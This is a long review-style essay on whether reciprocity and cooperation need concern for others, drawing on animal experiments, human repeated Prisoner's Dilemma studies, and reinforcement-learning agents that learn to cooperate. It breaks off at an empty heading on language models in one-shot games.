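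In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, the psychologist De Neys rejects the assumption that some responses come only from intuition and others only from deliberation. If he is right, concern for others could motivate a person both before and after she thinks about a decision. A better test of this concern than a deadline would therefore be to make sure people understand that contributing will cost them money and bring nothing back, and then see whether they still contribute.

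## Animals that return favours

Researchers cannot tell a monkey that a favour will bring nothing back and then see whether it still helps. They can measure how long animals will wait for food, how well they count and how much they remember, and compare these abilities with what returning favours seems to require. In *Why be nice?* (2004), Stevens and Hauser argued that most species do not wait, count or remember well enough, which would explain why reciprocity between unrelated animals is rare or absent. They thought most animal cooperation either helps relatives or, like hunting together, benefits every participant immediately.

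### Waiting, counting and remembering

An animal that helps in order to receive help later must still value that help despite the delay. Stevens and Hauser use a formula in which a reward of size A that arrives after a delay D is now worth

A/(1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. If the partner is certain to return a favour, doing it is worthwhile when b/(1 + kD) > c, so the delay must be shorter than (b/c − 1)/k. With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 2/k.

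| Species | Estimated k | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | 0.67 per second | 3 seconds |
| Rats | 0.17 per second | 12 seconds |
| People | 0.014 per month | 12 years |

The comparison is rough because the animals chose between amounts of food and the people between sums of money. Patience also varies with the situation. Blue jays strongly prefer immediate food in experiments, but in autumn they hide some of the acorns they find instead of eating them all.

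Counting matters because an animal that gives four apples and gets one back has made a bad exchange. A rat that must press a key four times for food usually presses the right number of times, but when the target is 24 it often presses between 20 and 30 times. Stevens and Hauser conclude that animals count precisely up to about four and estimate larger numbers. An animal could trade one banana for one banana, but in larger exchanges its partner could return slightly less than it received without the animal noticing.

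Even people have trouble remembering who did what. Stevens and Duque (2016), in *The psychology of reciprocal altruism*, describe an experiment in which people became worse at recalling a partner's last action as they dealt with more partners in between. Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, report that people keeping track of only ten partners made errors over 20% of the time. If two tit-for-tat players each misremember the other's last move 20% of the time, each has only about a 54% chance of cooperating in the sixth round. But people return favours despite such errors, so the errors are stronger evidence against the idea that people use tit-for-tat than against reciprocity itself.

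### Blue jays that had to wait for their food

Stephens, McLinn and Stevens tested the effect of impatience directly in *Discounting and reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002). As Stevens and Hauser describe the experiment, a blue jay chose between cooperating and defecting by landing on one of two perches. Its partner was a stooge that either always defected or played tit-for-tat. The two birds' choices determined how many food pellets each received. Depending on the condition, the pellets either arrived after every trial or collected in a clear plastic tube over several trials before the bird could eat them.

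An invented example shows why the tube should matter. Each payoff in the usual donation game is raised by one pellet so that none is negative. Mutual cooperation then brings each jay 3 pellets, defecting on a cooperator brings 4, and mutual defection brings each jay 1. Over four trials with a tit-for-tat partner, a jay that always cooperates collects 12 pellets and one that always defects collects 7. If the food arrives after each trial, an impatient jay compares 4 pellets now with 3 and defects. If all the food arrives at the end, defecting doesn't bring food any sooner, so even an impatient jay does better by cooperating.

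The jays cooperated consistently only when the food accumulated and the partner played tit-for-tat. This suggests that they were responding to their own payoffs, since a simple wish to help would not depend on when their own food arrived. They need not have worked out the partner's strategy, because a bird that learned by trial and error which perch led to more food could have behaved the same way. Stevens and Hauser saw no sign that the jays themselves played anything like tit-for-tat, and they doubted that such laboratory results apply to less controlled conditions.

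### Returning favours without keeping accounts

Schweinfurth and Call reply that the cognitive objection applies to only one kind of reciprocity. They distinguish four mechanisms by what an individual has to keep track of.

| Mechanism | What the individual keeps track of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired | Nothing, because help follows help automatically and at once | Plants and the fungi that live with them |
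| Attitudinal | A good or bad impression from the last encounter | Norway rats |
| Emotion-based | A liking that builds up over many encounters | Common vampire bats |
| Calculated | How much each partner has given | Adult humans |

Emotion-based reciprocity is close to what Schino and Aureli call emotional bookkeeping, an idea that *An evolutionary Ockham's razor to reciprocity* (Berra, 2014) defends. Suppose one macaque often grooms another. The second comes to like the first because it enjoys being groomed, and weeks later it takes the first one's side in a fight. The feeling is enough to make it help, so it needn't remember any particular grooming session or expect anything in return. Trivers gave gratitude a similar role in people.

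The timing of help among primates fits this account. Japanese macaques prefer to groom and support the individuals that have groomed and supported them most overall, but Berra reports that the link is weak over short periods. Over a year, researchers never saw related macaques support each other immediately after grooming. Experiments that test for a returned favour within minutes may therefore miss most of the reciprocity in these species.

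Feelings about a partner also remove the need for patience. In experiments, one Norway rat moves a platform that brings food to another, and up to six days later the second rat can do the same for the first. Rats give more food to partners that fed them than to partners that didn't. By the estimate above, a rat that helped only to get food later would have to receive it within about 12 seconds, so these rats are more likely to be responding to what their partner did before.

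Schweinfurth and Call attribute this behaviour to attitudes. Rats don't match the amount they received, and when a partner's behaviour has varied, they respond to the most recent encounter, although only one study had tested this. They don't seem to form lasting bonds even after living together for more than a year and a half. A good mood can't fully explain their generosity either, because rats that received food in another rat's presence returned the favour only if that rat had provided it. But female rats that have received help are also more generous to strangers, though they give over 20% more to the partner that helped them.

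A single species may use several mechanisms. Brown capuchin monkeys returned recent favours when tested in pairs. But when they could choose between two partners, they were more likely to share food with the one they had bonded with than with the one that had just fed them.

In 2019, Schweinfurth and Call found convincing evidence of calculated reciprocity in non-human animals in only one pair of orang-utans. Some of the negative results are less informative than others, because the capuchins in studies designed to detect calculation had failed a check of whether they understood the task.

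Calculated reciprocity also differs from explicit reasoning about reciprocity. An animal could return as much as it had received without considering how its partner would respond. One of Hume's farmers could work out that refusing to help would end the arrangement, even if he kept no count of past favours. The orang-utans may have kept track of what they gave and received, but that alone doesn't show that they foresaw the consequences of cheating.

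The researchers also define the types of reciprocity differently. Stevens and Duque count tit-for-tat as calculated reciprocity, because it requires accurate memory of what a particular partner last did. A rat guided by its impression of the last encounter might behave in much the same way, but Schweinfurth and Call would call its reciprocity attitudinal. These different definitions therefore account for part of the disagreement about how common reciprocity is. *Egg-trading worms start reciprocation with caution, respond with confidence* takes the broader view, stating that reciprocity is widely reported among animals and that cognitive limits are no longer recognised as an obstacle.

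### Balanced exchange without any memory of favours

Animals that give the most help to those who help them most aren't necessarily returning favours. If two monkeys of similar rank spend their days together, they may groom each other simply because they are close by. Researchers call this symmetry-based reciprocity, because the relationship is the same from both sides, so the help tends to balance.

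Campennì and Schino (2016), in *Symmetry-based reciprocity*, simulated groups of 50 agents that had no memory. Each agent was assigned a random number and repeatedly helped the available partner whose number was closest to its own. In a second version, agents moved around and helped the nearest partner. In both versions, some pairs exchanged a lot of help and others almost none, and agents tended to receive the most help from those they helped most. A correlation between help given and help received is therefore weak evidence that animals keep track of favours, even through their emotions.

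Campennì and Schino then let agents reproduce according to their payoffs and added selfish agents that never helped. The selfish agents always won, even when the recipient of help gained 50 times what the helper lost. A selfish agent with the right tag, or in the right place, receives as much help as a cooperator and gives none, and its partners never learn to avoid it. Campennì and Schino provisionally reject this mechanism as an explanation of reciprocity. They acknowledge in *Symmetry-based reciprocity* that simulations can't cover every case and that theirs included only help that left the helper worse off overall. Grooming that also benefits the groomer might persist without any record of favours.

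### Flycatchers and an owl

Experimenters can avoid the problem of correlations by controlling who helped first. Stevens and Duque describe such an experiment with pied flycatchers by Krams, Krama and colleagues (2008). When an owl appeared near a pair's nest, the pair attacked it. One neighbouring pair joined in and another did not. An hour later, owls appeared at both neighbours' nests at the same time. Of 32 pairs tested, 30 attacked the owl near the neighbours that had helped them, 2 stayed at their own nest, and none went to the neighbours that had not helped. If the 30 pairs had each chosen a neighbour at random, the chance of all of them choosing the one that had helped would have been less than one in a billion.

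Driving an owl away may also protect the helpers' own young. That could explain why flycatchers attack owls near other nests, but not why, when two neighbours were threatened, they all helped the same one. The choice required little memory or counting, since a bird had to remember only one event for an hour. It may not even have needed to recognise its neighbours. Stevens and Duque point out that a location can stand in for an individual, as when a fish returns to the place where a cleaner fish removed its parasites. The experiment doesn't show whether the flycatchers felt differently about the two neighbours or expected help with the next owl.

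### Vampire bats that share blood

Common vampire bats die within two to three days without a meal, and a bat that has fed may regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. In experiments that Schweinfurth and Call review, researchers removed a bat from its captive colony, kept it without food for a day and recorded which bats fed it when it returned. Most of the blood came from bats it had previously fed.

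Kinship may explain some of the food sharing, but it can't explain all of it. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection can favour feeding a relative that will never return the help. But the bats also fed unrelated partners, and past help predicted donations better than relatedness did. Bats with more unrelated companions also received more food when researchers temporarily removed their main partner.

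Harassment is another possible explanation, and Stevens and Hauser suggest that it may account for some apparently enforced cooperation in animals. A hungry bat might pester a fed one until giving up some blood was less trouble than resisting. If hungry bats pestered whoever was closest, past donations would predict later ones only because regular partners roost together. If they mainly pestered bats they had fed before, harassment would produce the same pattern as gratitude. Records of who fed whom can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers would also need to know whether bats still favoured past donors when different partners begged equally hard.

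Schweinfurth and Call think emotional bonds best explain the bats' behaviour. The bats' relationships can last more than ten years, and their food-sharing network closely follows their social bonds. Like the rats, the bats don't match the amount they give to the amount they receive. Their donations are linked to levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. This link is consistent with a feeling towards the partner but doesn't identify the feeling.

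### Why reciprocity may be hard to maintain or start

A simple mind may be capable of reciprocity, but natural selection also has to favour it. In *The Evolution of Reciprocity*, André (2010) points out that returning help makes sense only if a partner's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

If everyone plays tit-for-tat, nobody defects, so selection has no effect on how players respond to defection. When a mutant defects, the best response depends on what it will do next. Retaliation is best against a permanent defector. But if most mutants defect only once, forgiving players replace tit-for-tat players, and one-time defectors can then exploit the forgiving players, as in Zefferman's simulations.

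Most models avoid this difficulty by allowing only simple strategies, so that an individual who defects once can be expected to defect again. André finds this unrealistic for animals with complex brains, because the function of a brain is to make behaviour flexible. In his model, an individual's behaviour reveals its present circumstances. Sometimes an individual benefits from exchanging favours with a particular partner and sometimes it doesn't, perhaps because it has found a better partner. Only the individual knows whether it benefits. It copies the partner's last move while the exchange benefits it and defects otherwise. Since circumstances tend to last, a partner that has just defected will probably do so again, so it makes sense to stop helping it.

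For example, one individual gains 3 from receiving a favour and loses 1 by doing one. Its partner's circumstances have changed, so the partner now gains 1 and loses 4. The first needs to receive at least one favour for every three it does, but the partner would do at most one for every four it received, so no rate of exchange suits both. André proved that when this is so and circumstances change slowly enough, his strategy can resist any combination of rare mutants. He offers the theory mainly as an account of people, and thinks it is unclear how important reciprocity is in other animals.

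This argument is about whether reciprocity lasts once it is common. In André's model, it can also spread among defectors, with the help of a second strategy that cooperates only after its partner has. But this assumes that mutation can produce a complete reciprocator in one step. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, tested that assumption with simulated robots controlled by artificial neural networks. Reciprocity could evolve if it required very few mutations, but not if it required many. Among defectors, the ability to recognise and repay a helper is useless until some animals help first, and helping first brings no return until others can repay it.

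André's *Evolutionary parsimony* describes a possible way around this. Some help benefits the helper even if the partner does nothing in return. If an animal can't tell in advance which partners are worth helping, selection can favour trying each one and continuing only with those that prove worthwhile. Partners then benefit from giving something back, because this keeps the help coming. Whether reciprocity develops this way depends on which mutations arise. The same reasoning implies that selection will rarely reach the more elaborate equilibria of the folk theorem. A designer could give both players a complicated schedule of favours and punishments, but each mutation has to benefit its carrier among animals that don't yet follow the schedule.

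## People in repeated games: calculated and uncalculated cooperation

In a typical experiment, students at separate computers play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for small sums of money. They know what each choice will earn and how likely the game is to continue with the same partner after each round. When the game ends, everyone gets a new partner and starts again. Economists can set the continuation probability above or below the level at which self-interested reasoners could cooperate, and see whether people respond.

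### How much people respond to the future

When Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan first tried this in 1978, they found only a weak response. The share of participants who began by cooperating rose from 19% when the chance of another round was 0.105 to 36% when it was 0.895. But their participants played only one game under each condition, against a programmed opponent. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 articles. These participants played a series of games, usually with different partners.

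The table gives their estimates of how many people would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, which are equivalent to the usual donation game's. The second column gives the belief threshold, which is how sure Hume's farmers had to be of a cooperative partner.

| Continuation probability | Belief threshold | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
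| 0.105 | No belief is enough | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 6% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In the first game, people cooperated almost as often when another round was unlikely as when it was nearly certain. By the fifteenth game, the difference between these cooperation rates had grown to about 61 percentage points. Few participants, then, can have worked out the best choice from the instructions, although most understood how long the games would last. When Dal Bó asked his participants to estimate the average length, 71% gave the exact answer for a continuation probability of 0.5, and 56% did for 0.75.

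People learned partly from experiences that a flawless reasoner would have ignored. They were about 6 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of 5, even though chance alone had determined its length. They were 12 percentage points more likely to do so if their previous partner had started by cooperating. This response is more sensible, since one partner's choice is some evidence of what other people in the room will do.

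The belief threshold predicts cooperation better than whether cooperation is an equilibrium. In one experiment, a player needed to be only 5% confident of meeting a cooperative partner for cooperation to be worthwhile, and 86% of participants began their seventh game by cooperating. In another, a player whose partner defected lost eight times what mutual cooperation would have gained. The threshold was 80%, and hardly anyone cooperated, even though cooperation was still an equilibrium. By the fifteenth game, cooperation was about 11 percentage points higher for every 10 points the threshold was below 50%. When the threshold was above 50%, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games.

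Self-interested players who are unsure of one another should behave in roughly this way. But someone who enjoys returning favours and hates being exploited would also want more confidence in a partner when misplaced trust does more damage. The strategies people use could also come from either motive. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat accounted for most behaviour in 15 of the 17 sets of conditions that Dal Bó and Fréchette compared. People who punished a tit-for-tat player may have wanted to retaliate, or may not have worked out that forgiving often earns more.

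Comparing games of known and unknown length gives stronger evidence of calculation. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, people cooperated more when the game could always continue than when they knew which round was the last, even when both games lasted equally long on average. Simply liking cooperation wouldn't produce this difference. However, someone who wants to cooperate with cooperators may also stop cooperating near a known end, because she expects her partner to stop.

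### Returning a favour in the last round

Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, removed this ambiguity by having one player move after the other. In every round, the second mover decided in advance how to respond to cooperation and to defection, both if the round was the last and if it wasn't. The computer then revealed which case had occurred. A second mover who chose to defect against a cooperator in the last round could not be doing so out of fear of exploitation, because the first mover would already have cooperated.

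Two cooperators earned 22 points each, and two defectors earned 15 each. A lone defector earned 33 and left the other player with 10. After each round the game continued with probability 0.6, just under the 0.61 needed for cooperation between players who know each other to be selfish. In the main version of the experiment, with 30 pairs, 44% of second movers' choices were to defect in all four cases. Another 33% were to return cooperation only if the game continued, and 6% were to return it even in the last round. Less than 5% were to cooperate unconditionally.

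The people who would stop cooperating in the last round made 57% of the second movers' cooperative choices. This is good evidence that most cooperation in the experiment depended on the prospect of future rounds. The share of sincere reciprocators is very uncertain, though, because 6% of 30 people is only about two. Asking people to plan separately for the last round might have suggested that they should treat it differently, but Reuben and Suetens ran two further versions that told players beforehand whether the round was the last, and found no significant difference in behaviour.

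Those two or so sincere reciprocators may have led selfish players to cooperate too, as in the model by Kreps and colleagues. Reuben and Suetens calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that a selfish second mover should return cooperation until the last round if more than 2.8% of first movers are sincere reciprocators. But given how first movers actually responded, a second mover could expect about the same from imitating reciprocators in this way (48.0 points) as from always defecting (48.1).

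People may also stop cooperating in the last round without having calculated anything. *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error* (Reuben and Suetens, 2018) used payoffs that made it a mistake for a selfish player to return cooperation only while the game continued, whatever the player believed about the partner. This strategy was still among the most common cooperative ones. Some participants may have been following a rule of thumb, such as being nice to people they will deal with again. Such a rule takes the future into account, as calculation does, but people can follow it even when calculation would show that to be a mistake.

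### Favours of different sizes

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the cost and benefit of a favour stay the same in every round. Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, varied both. In each round, a computer drew a payoff for each of two players, and if either player vetoed the pair, both got nothing. One payoff could be negative, but their sum could not. If a player drew −20 and the partner drew 70, accepting was a favour that cost the player 20 and gave the partner 70.

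A self-interested reasoner would accept losses up to some limit, because vetoing a small loss would end an exchange of favours worth more than the loss. In the equilibrium that Cabral and colleagues considered most natural, the limit was 27, however much the partner stood to gain. Someone concerned for the partner would accept a loss of 20 more readily if the partner gained 90 rather than 30. Someone who wanted to repay kindness would accept larger losses for a partner who had accepted losses before.

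The 132 participants each played ten games. Every game lasted at least six rounds, after which each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. For 98 participants, or 74%, only their own payoff had a detectable effect on whether they accepted. Another 26 also responded to their partner's payoff. Cabral and colleagues estimated that under 4% took past kindness into account, though their published 2014 article reports that kindness affected behaviour more subtly.

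These shares probably understate concern for others. The researchers analysed each participant separately, so they could easily have missed a weak response to the partner's gain in about a hundred choices. The test for gratitude has another weakness, because a self-interested player who punishes vetoes would also treat a partner with a bad record worse. It helps that the researchers announced the last round in half of the sessions, because Dal Bó and Fréchette report that people who knew a round was the last behaved more as they would in a one-shot game.

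People also accepted larger losses when they kept the same partner for all ten games. Their average limit was about 19, compared with 10 to 13 when they changed partners after each game. Calculation could explain this, since the partners had a longer future together, but so could growing to like a familiar partner.

### Whether generous people cooperate more

If concern for others drives cooperation in repeated games, people who are generous when they can get nothing back should cooperate more. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, tested this with 278 people, mostly students from the Boston area. The participants first played repeated donation games in which each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. Each then played a dictator game, in which they received $6 and could give any part of it to a stranger who would get nothing else. Forty-five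 percent gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

A player who helped lost 2 units, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. The computer also reversed one move in eight, and players didn't know whether a partner's defection was deliberate. With these errors, always defecting was the only equilibrium when the benefit was 3. In that condition, people who gave money in the dictator game cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more than people who gave nothing. In the other three conditions, where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the estimated difference was only 4 points and could easily have been due to chance. People who had given nothing were even somewhat less likely than givers to defect all the time, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

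The backup view predicts almost this pattern. People who gave nothing when they could get nothing back cooperated about as much as generous people when cooperation could benefit them, and less when it couldn't. The errors also let players defect and hope that their partners would blame the computer. Self-interested cooperation largely survived this, although Rosas expects it to fail when people can hide what they do. This was a mild test, because players couldn't lie about their intentions or learn to hide them better.

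The result itself also warrants caution. Only 72 people, in three sessions, played the condition in which generosity mattered, and the difference from the other conditions was significant only after the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics. The selfish participants shared a room with generous ones, so the experiment can't show whether selfish people could have sustained cooperation alone. A dictator game measures kindness to someone who has done nothing for the giver, which is a different motive from gratitude, so a grateful person might still keep all $6.

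Dreber and colleagues also asked participants why they cooperated. A large majority rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the other player, doing the right thing or avoiding upsetting anyone. Alexander's warning that people flatter themselves applies less when the motive they report is selfish. But the participants were playing for points in an economics experiment, which may have made earning points seem the natural reason to give.

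In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that altruism, patience, gender, personality or attitude to risk affects cooperation when it can be an equilibrium. Yet people do differ consistently. Someone who cooperated in the first round of the first game was 29 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of later games. In one experiment, this link disappeared when the researchers took account of whether partners had talked and agreed to cooperate. Part of the difference between people may therefore be in how they act when they don't know what a stranger will do.

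### Intelligence

Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and their colleagues divided people into two groups by intelligence test score and had each group play only among themselves. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's account of an early version of this work, the groups behaved alike in the first game. When the continuation probability was high, the high-scoring group then learned to cooperate and the other did not. The groups did not diverge when the probability was lower. In the published version, *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Andis Sofianos also found that agreeableness and conscientiousness affected cooperation only temporarily.

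These results fit the repair view's prediction that people who reason less well will miss out on cooperation that would benefit them. They don't fit the simple idea that cleverer people are better at exploiting others. But each player saw everything the partner did, so clever participants couldn't cheat unseen, which is when intelligence should do harm according to the necessity view.

Separating the groups probably made the effect of intelligence look larger than it is for an individual, because one player's mistakes affect both players. If each player carries out their strategy wrongly in 5% of rounds, a pair has a 60% chance of getting through five rounds without a mistake. At 15%, the chance is 20%. In a 2022 follow-up, Proto and colleagues compared separate groups with mixed ones. People cooperated more overall in the mixed groups, where low scorers earned more than they did among themselves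 and high scorers earned less. The researchers attributed the pattern to low scorers making more mistakes in carrying out their strategies.

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against robots. Cognitive ability predicted how close participants came to optimal play, and other personal differences predicted a persistent bias towards cooperation. Since a robot has no welfare to care about, this bias is unlikely to be concern for the partner. It could be a habit carried over from dealing with people, and researchers could easily mistake it for kindness in experiments with human partners.

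### People with little concern for others

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues looked for people who behave like the self-interested agents of economic theory. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2014) reports that 31 of 446 residents of Tokyo suburbs kept all the money in every game they played. These people had high intelligence scores and tended to deliberate. Another 39 were almost as selfish but chose impulsively.

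A repeated game played by the two kinds of selfish people would be a good test of whether self-interested reasoning is enough for cooperation. If it is, the deliberate egoists should cooperate with regular partners as well as anyone does. On the repair view, the impulsive ones should often take a small immediate gain and lose the relationship. The games used to identify these two groups can't test either prediction, because generosity in those games brings no return.

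In *The Strategy of Psychopathy* (2013), Matthew Gervais and colleagues had participants talk together and then, without warning, play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Those who scored higher for callousness and manipulation on a questionnaire defected selectively. They defected more on partners who had interrupted them a lot and on partners they had found no sign of meeting again. Gervais and colleagues concluded that such traits lead people to defect on partners who have little to offer them.

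If this is right, a lack of concern for others makes cooperation depend more on what a relationship is worth. The callous participants may have calculated this value, or they may have just disliked people who kept interrupting them. They were ordinary participants, not psychiatric patients or prisoners, so people with severe psychopathy might behave differently.

### Children who share and children who help

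Children seem to start helping others before they become sensitive to repayment. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that 18-month-olds picked up things an adult had dropped and was reaching for, although the adult offered no reward or praise. In *The Shadow of the Future* (2015), Carla Sebastián-Enesco and Warneken varied whether the recipient would later be able to share in return. Five-year-olds shared more when repayment was possible, but three-year-olds did not.

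The order suggests that children don't start helping because they have worked out that others will help them back. However, a toddler who hands over a dropped peg loses almost nothing, so even slight concern for the adult would be enough to motivate helping. Sharing, by contrast, means giving up something the child wants. The five-year-olds' behaviour also doesn't show that they reason about the future, since by that age they have had plenty of chances to notice that children who share get more from others.

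### Games for money and ordinary favours

Laboratory games leave out much of what might make people care about each other. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, a game lasted three rounds on average, and the players had no way of becoming friends. Dreber and colleagues' participants earned about $22 each, including $10 for turning up. These results could not reflect the affection that would develop over years of helping a neighbour. The researchers also told players things that neighbours don't know, such as the exact chance of another round.

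Giving in dictator games does have some connection with behavior outside them. Dreber and colleagues cite studies linking it to charitable donations, and to whether people returned money from misaddressed envelopes they received months or years after the game. In their own data, people who reported more everyday kindness, such as helping a colleague who had made a mistake, gave more in the dictator game. But these reports didn't predict cooperation in the repeated games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. In the games where it couldn't, there was some evidence that people who reported more kindness cooperated less, which is hard to reconcile with their giving more in the dictator game.

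The experiments are therefore better evidence of what strangers can do without much concern for each other than of why friends usually cooperate. Two neighbours who exchange favours for years would behave the same way whether they cared about each other or were calculating what they would get back, and they don't know which favour will be the last. People who are about to move away do know, so researchers could test whether they still return the favours they owe.

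## Artificial agents: trained learners and language models

Programmers can remove something close to concern for others from an artificial agent and then see whether it still cooperates, which nobody can do with a person. A reinforcement learner is a program that tries actions and gradually comes to repeat the ones that raise a number called its reward. The designer writes the formula for the reward and can choose whether it includes another agent's payoff.

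### Rewards that make up for poor planning

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) showed that an agent with limited abilities can serve its designer's goal better if it is also rewarded for something other than that goal. For example, a robot meant to collect cans might collect more if it were rewarded for something else as well as for each can.

In one study, researchers simulated a bird on a grid of nine squares with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer's goal was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. When the worm was farther away than that, all actions looked equally good and the bird moved at random. The researchers therefore added a reward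 for doing something the bird hadn't done recently in the same place, which made it search systematically.

They looked for the best mixture of the two rewards at each planning depth from 0 to 9. A bird that didn't plan acted at random whatever its reward was. At some intermediate depths, the extra reward helped as much as planning two more steps ahead. A bird that planned eight steps ahead could find its way to the worm from anywhere, and no mixture did better than rewarding it only for eating.

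In a second experiment, the bird had practically no limit on planning but couldn't see a worm until it was standing on it.

| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Reward for eating only | 0.009 |
| Best mixture of eating and novelty | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird found fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. It may have kept returning to the place where it last ate, where the next worm never appears. In the best mixture of rewards, novelty counted almost seven times as much as eating.

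The bird lived alone, so these experiments don't test cooperation, but an invented example applies the same idea to the donation game. Suppose an agent plays against tit-for-tat with δ = 0.9 and considers only the present round. It defects, getting 3 and then nothing. If its designer adds a penalty of more than 1 for defecting against a cooperative partner, it cooperates and can expect a total of 20. An agent that looks one round further doesn't need the penalty. It compares 3 now and 0 next time with 2 now and a chance to take 3 next time, so it cooperates, and it makes the same choice every round. For this agent, the penalty brings no benefit with a regular partner and lowers its payoff in one-shot games.

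The penalty plays the same role for the short-sighted agent that guilt plays for people on the repair view. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent without limits would never need a reward that differed from its designer's goal. Samuelson and Swinkels similarly concluded that evolution would need to give a perfectly informed animal only one desire, to have descendants.

### Rewards that evolve

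A designer who doesn't know which reward would work can use selection to find one. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment of this kind, which used two five-player games. In one, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In the other, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who pick quickly leave nothing for later. Each learner was rewarded for its own apples and could also receive a second reward, which a small neural network calculated from what every player had recently earned. Selection acted on these networks.

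Without the second reward, groups earned about 0 in the cleaning game and 400 in the other game. Adding the reward did not raise earnings in the cleaning game, and raised them only moderately in the other, when players met at random, each had its own network, and selection favoured networks whose owners did well. Players cooperated successfully when the researchers grouped the most cooperative ones together. They also did so in random groups if all five players shared a network and selection favoured networks whose groups earned the most. Grouping cooperative players together without the second reward did not help.

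These results fit the earlier models of evolving preferences, in which concern for others spreads when its benefits go mainly to others who have it. They are weaker evidence on whether a self-interested reasoner needs such concern, because these learners improved by trial and error and had no explicit model of how others would respond. Players could fine one another, and a good reasoner might have used fines to deter free-riders.

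### Seeing a partner's need and sharing it

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) separated knowing about another agent's need from being affected by it. One simulated agent had food, and its partner could get food only if the first agent passed it some. At every step, an agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low energy. The simulation ended if either agent went without food for too long.

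The agent with the food was rewarded for reducing its own need. It rarely passed food when it had no information about its partner, and still rarely did when it could see whether its partner's energy was low. In a third version, the reward also counted the partner's need, at half the weight of the agent's own. The agent then passed food often, although it couldn't see when its partner needed it. When it had both this reward and the information about its partner, it passed food mainly when the partner's energy was low.

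It is unsurprising that the agents did not help in the first two versions, because the partner could never give anything back. As with parental care, knowing about another's need was not enough to produce help. The agents that did help resemble Stich's hedonistic father, since they relieved a partner's need in order to relieve their own.

In a further experiment, both agents could move around and gather food. Hunger or a random injury could immobilise either one, which then depended on the other for food. Helping could now benefit the helper, because a partner that survived might later rescue it. Learners with purely selfish rewards still didn't help, even when they could see each other's energy. This is better evidence that ordinary trial-and-error learning can miss the benefits of reciprocity, though it doesn't show that a capable planner would miss them too.

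### Learners that influence one another

Simple learners also have trouble in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that researchers in 2018 found that independently trained agents kept defecting. They then built LOLA, an agent that predicts how its own moves will change what its partner learns. To the researchers' surprise, LOLA agents discovered tit-for-tat, although nothing in the agents' rewards favoured a partner's welfare.

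LOLA needed a built-in model of how its partner learned. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained neural networks to maximise their own payoffs in games of 100 rounds. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random, and had to infer from its partner's moves what kind of partner it had. The learners learned to cooperate under both training methods the researchers tried.

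Weis and colleagues traced this to a process that one of them, Alexander Meulemans, had described with others in 2025. A network that plays against many different strategies learns to work out what its partner is doing and adapt within a single game. But a partner can extort a player that adapts, by making helping worthwhile while keeping most of the gains. For example, suppose an extortioner in the usual donation game returns a favour five times out of seven and never helps after a defection. The other player gives up 1 with each favour and gets back 15/7 on average, so it does best by always helping. It then earns about 1.14 a round, and the extortioner about 2.29.

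If both players follow the extortioner's rule, their help gradually falls to zero. Each would then gain by being more generous, because a favour still brings back more than the player gives up. When Weis and colleagues trained extortionate networks against each other, this incentive made both more cooperative.

Two changes to the training led to mutual defection. In one, the networks played only against another learner, so they never learned to adapt to different partners. In the other, they were told at the start of each game who their partner was, so they didn't need to infer this. This information prevented cooperation because it stopped the networks from developing the ability that made them responsive to pressure.

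A perfect reasoner that knew the game had 100 rounds would defect in every round, by backward induction. Weis and colleagues say that their small networks treat 100 rounds much like an endless game, so the players' limited capacity helps cooperation, as it does in Neyman's models. But selfish learners don't always reach cooperation. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), a population of them could end in permanent defection or in nearly the best possible cooperation, depending on differences in how fast its members learned.

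These networks have no built-in weight on a partner's payoff, unlike the Bayesian Reciprocator, and don't need to read a partner's code, unlike FairBot. They are good evidence that cooperation between two players doesn't require concern for others. But each player sees every move the other makes, so Rosas could reply that the networks had no opportunity to cheat unseen. Their success also doesn't show that they reason explicitly about reciprocity, since training may have given them habits that happen to earn high payoffs.

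### Language models in one-shot games

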